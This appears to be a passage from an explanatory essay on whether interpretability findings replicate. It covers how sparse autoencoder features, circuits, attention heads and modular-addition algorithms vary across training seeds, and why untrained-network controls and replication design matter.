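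They then changed the TopK design in three steps. AbsTopK, which other researchers had proposed, allows a feature's strength to be negative, so one direction can represent both a concept and its opposite. iSAE also penalises dictionaries in which features that tend to be active together point in similar directions. Finally, iSAE-ME replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. The table shows the results on Pythia 160M, where each SAE used 40 features at a time. The last column converts their measure of overlap into a number of features.

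| Design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Active features in common, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | about 23 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | about 31 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | about 28 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | about 22 |

On artificial data with a known dictionary, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly stable and accurate. On Pythia, a real language model, iSAE was more stable than TopK but reconstructed slightly worse, while iSAE-ME reconstructed best but was a little less stable than TopK. The abstract describes a design with "lower reconstruction error and improved stability", which holds for the artificial data but not for any single version on Pythia. The simplest change, allowing negative strengths, improved stability the most on Pythia. The design in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), which makes the SAE learn its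 features in a fixed order of importance, can also help.

Another approach is to accept that single runs vary and combine several of them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. The method requires several training runs instead of one, and some features drifted towards less stable directions during the final training, which suggests that those directions are somewhat useful for reconstruction. This seems the most promising proposal so far because it uses failed replications to decide which features to leave out.

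### Does a useful list have to be the only one?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the network really uses. *PhysSAE* (2026) takes a similar view of SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, and the paper interprets the differing sets of features as equally valid ways to divide up the same activations.

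Two SAEs that disagree can both be nearly right, as one of Song and colleagues' experiments shows. They made artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with room for 160. The SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because each used its spare room differently. Disagreement between two SAEs can therefore exaggerate how wrong either of them is. This only partly answers Nelson and colleagues' objection that interpretability is supposed to uncover the true mechanism, so two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms can't both be right. On a real network, nobody knows how many true features there are, or whether "true feature" is even the right idea.

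Whether it matters that another training run would produce different features depends on how they are used. Someone who wants a direction that detects spam or makes a model more polite can test it on that task. If it works, it doesn't matter that another SAE would have produced a different one. Differences between runs do matter when someone claims that a list of features is complete. If an auditor searches an SAE for a feature related to deception and finds none, a second SAE might still contain one, since each run misses interpretable features that others find. For TopK SAEs of the kind tested, there is strong evidence that a single training run doesn't find every feature.

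A researcher can easily check a claim about a single feature by training three more SAEs with new random seeds. A feature that returns in at least 95% of runs has at least about an 86% chance of appearing in all three, while one that returns in at most 5% of runs has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance. If the feature appears in none of them, it may still be a useful direction for steering the model, but she shouldn't call it one of the network's own units.

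## Which circuits and attention heads return in another model

A feature is at most part of an explanation of how a network does something, so researchers look for the circuit responsible. A second network may lack the behaviour, produce it by a different method, or use the same method in a different part of the network. In the studies so far, the behaviour is what returns most reliably in a new training run, and the circuit's location is what returns least reliably. Whether the method counts as having returned depends on how precisely researchers describe it.

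### How to find a circuit

Given the text "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should predict "Sara". To find the parts of the network responsible, a researcher also runs it on a prompt in which the second "Lisa" is replaced with a different name. She copies one part's activations from that run into the original run and measures how much weaker the prediction of "Sara" becomes. The circuit consists of the parts whose replacement makes the prediction much weaker. To measure the circuit's error, she can disable everything else and count how often the circuit's answer differs from the full network's.

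Even a small language model has thousands of connections, so testing each one this way is slow. A popular method called EAP-IG estimates the effects instead. It multiplies the change in a connection's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that activation changes. The gradient differs from one prompt to the other, so EAP-IG averages it over several steps between them. It then keeps the highest-scoring connections that form a path from input to output.

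### Different circuits from the same network

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuit changes when a researcher repeats the search. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of the newer Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: the task with Lisa and Sara, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

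The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 25 connections each that share 18 have an overlap of 18/32, or about 0.56. The table shows the average overlap across the models and tasks.

| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
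| Fresh prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling the original prompts, which leaves out some and repeats others, changed the circuits more than using fresh prompts did. This is odd, because statisticians use resampling for the very reason that the variation it produces usually resembles the variation between fresh samples. The fresh prompts came from templates and may have been more uniform. Many of the circuits were also poor. A circuit whose output differs from its network's on 44% of prompts explains little of what the network does, so its instability is weak evidence about better circuits. The circuits from GPT-2 Small were more accurate and more stable than those from Llama, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to apply the method to larger models.

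The search result also depends on settings such as how a researcher disables a part of the model. The researcher can copy in activations from the contrasting prompt, use an average over many prompts, or set the activations to zero. Méloux and colleagues cite Miller and others (2024) on how a circuit's score depends on this choice. When Méloux and colleagues tested the task about years, copying gave a circuit with an error of 20%, averaging gave 19%, and averaging separately for each position in the sentence gave 41%.

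They tried seven combinations of settings on that task with one of the Llama models. Six gave circuits with errors of 19% or 20%, but those circuits had little in common. One had 10 connections and another had 28, and they shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). A researcher who tried just one combination would have had no reason to suspect that the other circuit existed.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit study report how much its circuits overlap under resampling. That would help, but a stable circuit can still be a bad one. When they disturbed GPT-2 Small with strong random noise instead of a contrasting prompt, the circuits became more alike but performed poorly.

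### Several circuits can all be right

Two circuits with little in common might both be correct. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the field's standards.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

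They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has more than one:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Researchers tested whether some neurons carry out a step such as "A OR B" by changing the result of that step in the algorithm, making the matching change to the neurons, and checking whether the algorithm and the network gave the same final answer. The answers always matched for both algorithms, with 159 different ways of assigning steps to neurons.

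Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by a redundant connection, so the counts overstate the number of distinct explanations. But the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and a demanding intervention test could not determine which one the network used.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models differ from these networks and have far more to learn, so the problem of multiple interpretations could be milder in them. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem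 to disappear would have to show why.

Preferring the simplest explanation would reduce the number of explanations, but they doubt that a researcher should reject a completely different one just because it needs one more neuron. They also consider a pragmatic answer, that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. As with sparse autoencoders, this works better for steering a network than for learning what it really computes.

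A failed replication of a circuit can be hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit in a network and a different one in its sibling. Both networks might contain both circuits, and the search might have returned a different one each time. Before concluding that the siblings work differently, she should look for the first circuit's algorithm in the second network. She should also repeat the search on the first network to learn how much the results vary within one network.

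### Attention heads in 1,200 networks

Comparing individual heads avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require a circuit search. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,200 GPT-style language models of 26 kinds. They used 50 random seeds for each kind with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and five for each kind with 12 layers, the size of GPT-2 Small.

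For each head and prompt, the researchers recorded a grid of how much each token attends to the others. They compared heads by the cosine similarity of their grids, averaged over 100 prompts, and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of each sibling model. A head's stability is its average similarity to these matches.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models. Letting a head match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, although middle-layer heads more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

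Even unrelated heads have some similarity, because attention is never negative, and choosing the best of eight candidates raises the score further. A stability of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of the heads returned. The first token in these models can attend only to itself, so its attention is identical in every head. This raises similarity most in short prompts, which may partly explain why stability fell sharply as Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 tokens to 50. They also found that heads within an early or late layer resemble each other, while those within a middle layer are more distinct. A head that resembles many others is easier to match, so some of the dip in the middle layers may reflect how varied their heads are. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would help to separate these effects.

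Training methods also affected stability. Layers with larger weights in the part of each head that determines what it looks for tended to be less stable. Bali and colleagues therefore retrained the models with AdamW, a version of the usual training algorithm that uses weight decay to steadily shrink the weights. Heads in the 8- and 12-layer models became substantially more stable, and the models predicted text about as well as before. So whether a head returns depends partly on the training method, and a head that fails to replicate under one method may replicate under another.

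The **residual stream**, the running total to which every layer adds its output, scored as more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it with a different score, which ignores rotations. Two networks that store the same information along different directions can therefore match perfectly, much as two sets of unstable features can span the same subspace. The result may mean that the stream is more stable, or only that the test is easier to pass. If the stream is more stable, that could explain how siblings with different heads produce similar text.

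They also removed heads one at a time to measure how much each contributed to predicting text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to contribute more, but the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern holds, some of the heads most worth explaining are also the least likely to have a close counterpart in a sibling model.

### Which lamb?

An attention head can have a counterpart in another model that performs the same function at a different position. *Start Making Sense(s)* gives an example from the Pythia models. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a model needs the earlier word to tell the meanings apart. The researchers used 504 pairs of sentences like these, which people had rated for how closely the two meanings were related. They measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of the shared word predicted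 those ratings. Distances in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, accounted for 15% of the variation in the ratings, and those in the 410-million-parameter model accounted for 52%.

In the small model, two heads in layer 3 began to attend from "lamb" to the word before it at about the time the model's score improved. Disabling these heads lowered the score by a larger share of its original value than disabling other heads in the same layer, a difference of about 21 percentage points. This is good evidence that they help tell the meanings apart.

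It doesn't show that this is all they do, or that they do it in every sentence. When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended mainly to "of", apparently because it attends to the previous word, whatever that is. The other still attended to "friendly", but when the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads responded. The larger model had heads that still worked after all these changes, but disabling six of them had a tiny effect, possibly because others among its 384 heads could do the same work.

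The researchers then followed nine seeds of the small model through 154 checkpoints. Attention to the helpful word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed, and the scores also changed sharply at similar times. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. The seeds matched well on development but not on position, two of the axes that Trott proposed for comparing circuits.

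Someone who looked only in layer 3 would have reported a failed replication about half the time. A better claim is that such a head forms in layer 3 or 4, which a tenth seed could prove wrong. It is still unknown whether the heads also have the same function, because the experiments that disabled heads covered only the two main models.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have studied one small task, modular addition, so thoroughly that they can compare algorithms as well as heads. Modular addition works like a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. The networks were trained on 30% of the possible sums, which they soon memorised. Much later, after roughly 10,000 passes through the data, they began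 to answer the others correctly. This happened with all five random seeds shown.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the weights. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

1. It places each number on a circle, with a at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It adds the two angles, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and a similar formula for the sine.
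3. It scores each possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The last step is needed because one circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from its nearest neighbours, which score 0.998. Each frequency arranges the numbers around its circle in a different order, so the runner-up on one circle is usually far from the right answer on another. The main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. Erasing those five reduced its performance to chance, while erasing all the others slightly improved it. A formula based on the five accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

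In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and found networks that did not seem to use it. Step 2 of the Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide. The researchers trained networks with attention fixed at a constant value and proposed that these use another algorithm, the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle.

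On a clock face, for example, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the point halfway between 7 and 9 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 o'clock, as does every other pair whose midpoint lies on the line through 2 and 8, away from the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre even though their sums differ.

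This gives the two algorithms different scores for an answer c:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos w(a − b)/2| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to almost nothing when a and b are nearly opposite. Only a network that uses the Pizza method should therefore be less confident about such pairs, and the fixed-attention network was less confident about them. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in that network's outputs and the Clock formula for 75%. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed one step, the doubling of the midpoint's angle, only by listing a layer's outputs for every possible input, which shows what the layer computes but not how.

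Zhong and colleagues found that the Clock does not always replicate, then varied how much of the learned attention a network could use, from none to all of it. Networks with little attention tended towards the Pizza and those with more towards the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Like the season in Loewi's frog experiments, attention was a condition that researchers could test to explain why a result did not always replicate.

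Zhong and colleagues also found networks that fitted neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of their networks with two to four layers. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Part of this difference may arise because Zhong and colleagues required a circularity score of at least 99.5% and trained many networks with unusual attention.

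### One algorithm after all?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. The researchers downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group together. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc. Averaging points on a circle produces such a disc, but the Clock should produce only its edge. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

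This is a failure of robustness, because the networks were the same and only the analysis changed. It is strong evidence against the original description of the Clock network's middle stage, but the two networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues had scored each network from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that its confidence depends less on the distance between a and b. The Clock network scored 0.85 and the Pizza network scored 0.17. The networks may begin the calculation in the same way and finish it differently.

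Largely the same team had already proposed a more general description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), which compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. In a network, the neurons of each frequency similarly favour a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The groups don't have sharp boundaries, so the method works even for a prime modulus such as 59, which can't be split into smaller factors.

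This description covers the Clock and the Pizza, and it also helps with a dispute about a related task. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use a generalised Clock for many kinds of mathematical group, including the ways of reordering a list. Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reordering under the same conditions and found that the networks sorted the possible reorderings into sets instead. McCracken and colleagues treat those sets as an exact version of their own fuzzy groups.

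This description is general, but it makes a testable prediction. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate right answers from wrong ones grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the clock's size. They then trained networks on clocks of many sizes, and the number of frequencies grew as predicted. They cannot yet explain why one-layer networks without a learned first step use every possible frequency, while networks with that step or a second layer use only a handful. They also have not tested the many groups between clocks and reorderings.

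In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why some details change with the random seed. They trained a network with 512 neurons to add hours on a 23-hour clock. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. They showed mathematically, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequencies in each neuron compete during training. Which frequency wins depends on how strong each one was in the random starting weights and how well its input and output waves were aligned. Neurons with the same frequency then cancel out each other's errors.

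The theory therefore explains why a neuron's frequency need not return in a sibling model. Someone who knows the starting weights can predict which frequency will dominate. Researchers have also found the general mechanism in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a model that generates images of the answers combines waves in the same way.

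### Behaviour, algorithm and location

The two best-studied cases give different answers at different levels.

| Level of the claim | Ambiguous words | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | All nine seeds improve at similar times, though final scores vary | All five seeds shown learn to answer new sums |
| Algorithm | Every seed has a head that attends to the helpful word, but its function is untested in most | The general method returns in many designs, but researchers dispute the exact steps |
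| Location | Layer 3 in about half of the seeds, layer 4 in the rest | Starting weights influence which neuron gets which frequency |

Behaviour is more likely to match across models than the location of the computation behind it, because training directly rewards a network's outputs and not where it computes them. Even so, behaviour matches only approximately, and the sibling Pythia models gave different answers to science questions.

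The modular addition networks are also tiny, and mathematicians already understood the task. Nobody has compared algorithms across seeds in nearly as much detail for language models, so the middle row has the thinnest evidence. As with Trott's axes, researchers who add evidence should say in advance which level they are testing.

A company that monitors a model by watching one attention head will have to find that head again whenever it trains a new model, and check that disabling it still has the same effect. The head doesn't need to be in the same place in other models.

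## Findings that replicate and are still false

Repeating a study protects against bad luck, which changes from one attempt to the next, but much less against an error repeated in every attempt. For example, an attention head may turn up in every sibling network and still do something other than what researchers think it does.

### The same error twice

Suppose the assistant in the walking study knows who has walked, hopes that walking helps, and reads the word list a little more slowly to the walkers. The walkers remember two more words for that reason alone. A second and a third laboratory copy the procedure faithfully, with equally hopeful assistants, and also find a gap of two words.

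The earlier calculation for a field with 1,000 hypotheses assumed that false claims pass a test only by chance. Suppose instead that 50 of the 900 false hypotheses are tested with a flawed design that gives a positive result 80% of the time, as often as a test of a real effect would. The table shows how many claims pass each stage.

| Stage | True | False, flawed design | False, lucky | Share true |
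|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 80 | 40 | 43 | 49% |
| One replication, same design | 64 | 32 | 2 | 65% |
| Two replications, same design | 51 | 26 | 0 | 67% |
| One replication, new design without the flaw | 64 | 2 | 2 | 94% |

The first replication removes nearly all the lucky claims. Further repetitions add almost nothing, because the flawed claims pass as easily as the true ones, so the share of true claims cannot rise above two-thirds. A single replication that plays everyone a recording of the list improves that share far more than repeating the original procedure does.

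### Communities that settle on the wrong model

Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, simulated communities of scientists to test whether replicating results (which they call "reproducing" them) is associated with finding the truth. The simulated scientists try to work out which of 14 equations generated their data. Each equation predicts an outcome from up to three factors. For example, an equation might predict recall from walking, age and time of day. It can also include interactions, such as walking helping more in the morning.

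One equation is the current consensus. At each step, a randomly chosen scientist proposes a rival, the true equation generates 100 new observations, and whichever of the two equations scores better becomes the consensus. There are four types of scientist:

- Tess, the theory tester, adds one factor to the consensus or removes one.
- Mave, the maverick, ignores the consensus and picks any equation at random.
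- Bo, the boundary tester, adds interactions to the consensus to see where it stops holding.
- Rey, the replicator, repeats the previous comparison with new data.

An equation with more terms always fits the data at least as well, so the scoring rule has to penalise complexity. Devezer and colleagues tried two standard rules, and under both of them the lower score wins:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

SC = k ln n − 2 ln L

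Here k is the number of parameters, L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the equation, and n is the number of observations. With 100 observations, the penalty for each extra parameter is 2 points under AIC and about 4.6 under SC, so SC favours simpler equations.

The first simulations left out Rey and used data with little noise. The table shows how much of the time the true equation was the consensus.

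| Community | AIC | SC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all Tess | 47% | 67% |
| Almost all Mave | 41% | 72% |
| Almost all Bo | 25% | 48% |
| Equal mix | 36% | 62% |

Bo does badly because she only adds terms, which moves the consensus towards equations that are too complicated. A psychologist who responds to every failure by adding another condition ("only young people, only in the morning") does much the same thing.

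Devezer and colleagues then added Rey and held Tess and Bo strictly to their strategies. Communities dominated by Bo replicated their results almost perfectly, but they took about 1,590 steps on average to reach the true equation and spent little time there. Communities dominated by Mave found the truth fastest and spent much longer there, although their results replicated less often. Across all the simulations, the correlation between the replication rate and the time spent at the truth was −0.02.

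Devezer and colleagues illustrate the reason with a toy case. Suppose there are three equations and the scientists only ever compare the two false ones. The one closer to the truth will usually win, and that result will replicate, but nobody will ever find the true equation. Bo often does this, comparing two false equations whose predictions differ so much that the same one wins every time. Mave often compares equations that make similar predictions, so noise can decide the winner.

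Whether the simulation produces false findings that replicate depends on what counts as a finding. "Equation A fits better than equation B" is true and should replicate. The error is concluding that A is the true equation. The simulation is therefore better described as producing true findings that answer the wrong question, which is probably common in real science too.

The assumptions also make replication look less useful than it is. The model's scientists have no memory, so a consensus that has won fifty tests is replaced after losing one. Rey's repetitions never add up to evidence for or against an equation, whereas real researchers can combine results and abandon a claim that keeps failing. Devezer and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Even in their model, results replicate more often than average when the true equation is the consensus. The mixed community also never had the worst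 outcome on any measure, which is a good argument for having both replicators and mavericks.

### Is the experiment ready to be repeated?

Devezer and Buzbas (2025), in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, argue that most experiments are not ready for replication, because nobody could interpret the result. A success can have as many explanations as a failure. If the second laboratory finds a benefit from walking, the cause might be the walk, the slow reading or a new flaw in the second experiment. Devezer and Buzbas add that when each replication in a series differs slightly from the original, the series estimates the average success rate of all those different experiments. That average could be 80% even if an exact repetition of the original would almost never succeed.

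Devezer and Buzbas would have researchers explore first. Michael Faraday varied the direction of motion, the shape of the circuit and which part of it moved before he settled on what he called a "truly elementary" demonstration that magnets can induce electric currents. He learned which conditions the effect needed and could leave out the rest. Devezer and Buzbas call an experiment reduced to its indispensable conditions a **minimum viable experiment**. Its replications would be easy to interpret, but they concede that researchers may never reach this ideal and might learn little from repeating such an experiment.

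This is good advice about what to do with a puzzling effect, but it sets too high a standard for replication. A result can be evidence even if it has more than one possible explanation. In the field with 50 flawed designs, a failed replication with the same design lowers the chance that a claim is true from 49% to 25%, while a successful one raises it to 65%. A second success adds less than two percentage points. When the original design might be flawed, a researcher can therefore learn more from a failure than from a success.

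A clear failure to replicate also rules something out, whatever the design was measuring. If 150 students per group show no gap, nobody needs to explain how the psychologist's procedure adds two words. Exploration often starts with such a failure. Loewi's critics had little reason to think about the season until the experiment stopped working. Devezer and Buzbas accept that replications can gradually add evidence and show where an effect holds, but they rightly reject the belief that a replication can separate true claims from false ones by itself.

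### Research that nobody can repeat

Some research cannot be repeated at all. *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality* (Leonelli, 2018) compares six kinds of research by how much control researchers have over the conditions. Programmers control everything and can expect identical output. Clinical trials come close, and their results are similar from one run to the next. Biologists who study mice control much less, since food, bedding and light all affect the animals. They may repeat an experiment to find out what makes the results vary.

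An archaeologist with a unique find can only claim that another skilled person would have handled and interpreted it similarly. Likewise, a doctor writing a case report can only claim that another trained observer would have noticed the same patterns. Anthropologists who live with the people they study expect different observers to see different things, so they describe their own circumstances in detail and let readers judge how these shaped the account.

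Leonelli concludes that repeating the same method is a poor standard for research as a whole. She worries that funders who insist on it will encourage scientists to write tidy general protocols and stop reporting the local details that explain why results differ. She prefers triangulation, or checking whether different methods and sources lead to the same conclusion. The sociologist Harry Collins, who described the experimenter's regress, also has doubts about replication, but he disagrees with her and thinks science should keep it as an aspiration even when it can't be achieved.

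This dispute is partly about the definition of replication. Nosek and Errington's criterion does not require the same method, so much of what Leonelli calls triangulation would count as replication. Triangulation also protects better against shared errors, as the last row of the first table shows. But when results disagree, it is harder to tell which is wrong if they came from different methods than if a laboratory repeated the same procedure. Researchers need both triangulation and repetition of the same procedure to test a claim about what usually happens, such as that walking helps students memorise, but they cannot repeat a single event and do not need to in order to test a claim about it.

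### Emotions in a dead fish

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Functional MRI divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests whether the signal in each changes with the task. A standard analysis of the time found voxels in the salmon that appeared to respond to the photographs.

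The false result came from running many tests without correcting for their number. If an analysis tests 10,000 voxels with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about ten will pass by chance. Neuroscientists already knew how to correct for this, but many did not do it, and the salmon study helped make the correction more common.

A second dead salmon would probably have shown a "response" too, but in different voxels. The claim that some part of the brain responds to the photographs would then replicate every time despite being false, while the claim that a particular voxel responds would fail at the first attempt. Vague claims are easier to replicate, so their successful replications deserve less trust.

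*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. The equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Maps meant to highlight the parts of an image a network relied on can look just as sensible after its weights are scrambled. Researchers have also obtained plausible circuits from random networks, and others have proved that a popular method for matching a network to an algorithm can succeed on such networks.

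Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. They then trained a **probe**, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It did better than chance, probably because even random weights preserve some trace of which words went in, and the probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The usual correction for multiple tests would not remove this result, because it isn't luck, and another random network would probably give much the same score.

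### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the same for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored descriptions of the features for accuracy on new passages, much as Paulo and Belrose did.

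Descriptions of features from trained and random networks scored about equally well, especially in the larger models. One feature from an untrained copy of the largest model responded to the word "papers", and another to "trainers". Anyone who saw only the descriptions and scores might have believed the network had learned these concepts.

This could be because every word enters the network as its own fixed list of numbers, and most words are rare. Random weights transform the list for "papers" in the same way each time, so the word still has a recognisable direction for an SAE to find. Heap and colleagues tested this with a further control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance.

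The features from untrained networks are real in one sense, since those directions do respond to those words. The false claim is that training put them there. The trained networks did differ in a way that the scores missed. Features in their later layers, such as one for economic development and growth, responded to a wider range of words, while features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues leave open that SAEs learn something from trained networks, but conclude that a high average score is not enough to show it.

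### What a second seed cannot catch

A second training run changes the random seed and keeps the text, the architecture, the training method and the analysis tool the same. If a pattern comes from the text or the tool, it will return in every sibling, and the researcher will count each return as a success. An untrained network removes the training and keeps everything else, so a pattern that survives did not need training. The two checks answer different questions:

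| | Missing from untrained networks | Present in untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns in siblings** | Training reliably produces it | The text, architecture or tool may be enough to produce it |
| **Does not return in siblings** | Training produced it this time, or the search found it by luck | Probably an accident of one network or one search |

The untrained network is also the cheaper check, since random weights cost almost nothing and every sibling needs a full training run.

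Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. The researcher applies her method to B random networks, counts how many score at least as well as the trained one, and calculates

p = (1 + number that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Suppose a researcher claims that training taught a network the colour blue. Her evidence is an SAE feature whose description correctly predicts 90% of the time whether a passage will activate it. She finds a matching feature in all nine sibling networks, with scores from 88% to 92%, so the finding replicates. She then finds such a feature in each of 20 untrained networks, and nine of these features score 90% or more. That gives p = 10/21, or 0.48, so the feature is no evidence that training taught the network anything about blue.

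So she narrows her claim to say that the feature distinguishes "blue" the colour from "blue" meaning sad, which a network can only do by using the surrounding words. On fresh text, the feature gets this right 85% of the time in the original network and 81% to 87% of the time in the siblings. The best of the 20 untrained networks scores 58%, so none matches the original and p = 1/21, or 0.048. The narrower claim passes both checks.

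With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, and a single random network that happens to do well can push it above 0.05. Méloux and colleagues report that probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from 20 random copies at any layer. With so few copies, that result is better treated as undetermined than as proof that BERT encodes nothing about sentiment, especially since its lead over the random copies grew in later layers. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test.

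*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shows that a stable score can be misleading. It tests networks that read EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). On one dataset, three untrained copies of a network called REVE, each with a different seed, scored 0.691, 0.696 and 0.687, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pretrained REVE scored 0.793, so about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing required no pretraining. Applying random weights directly to the raw signal, without the network, gave 0.505, which suggests that REVE's architecture accounts for much of the score. For another network, BIOT, pretraining made almost no difference on one task (0.836 against 0.835), though that comparison used just one untrained copy.

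Other findings pass when checked against untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the activations of three language models and repeated the search on untrained copies. Two of the untrained models had no features that met the threshold, and the third had 11.

The same control works when an AI system does the interpreting. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude has to say what task a network performs. Some of the networks are untrained, and the prompt always allows "untrained" as an answer. If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, it is relying on what it expected to find. Without that control, Claude, like Spee's witch court, could reach only one verdict.

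### Errors that both checks miss

A finding can appear in every sibling, be absent from every random network and still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues call the random network "a very low bar" and want researchers to test an explanation against explicit rivals. The researcher has to state which questions the explanation should answer (such as what happens when a certain head is disabled), what kinds of explanation she will consider, and how she will measure their errors. If two rivals do equally well, as the two algorithms for XOR did, she should report both. In the walking study, the rival explanations would be that walking helps and that the assistant reads slowly. They predict different results if the list is played from a recording instead.

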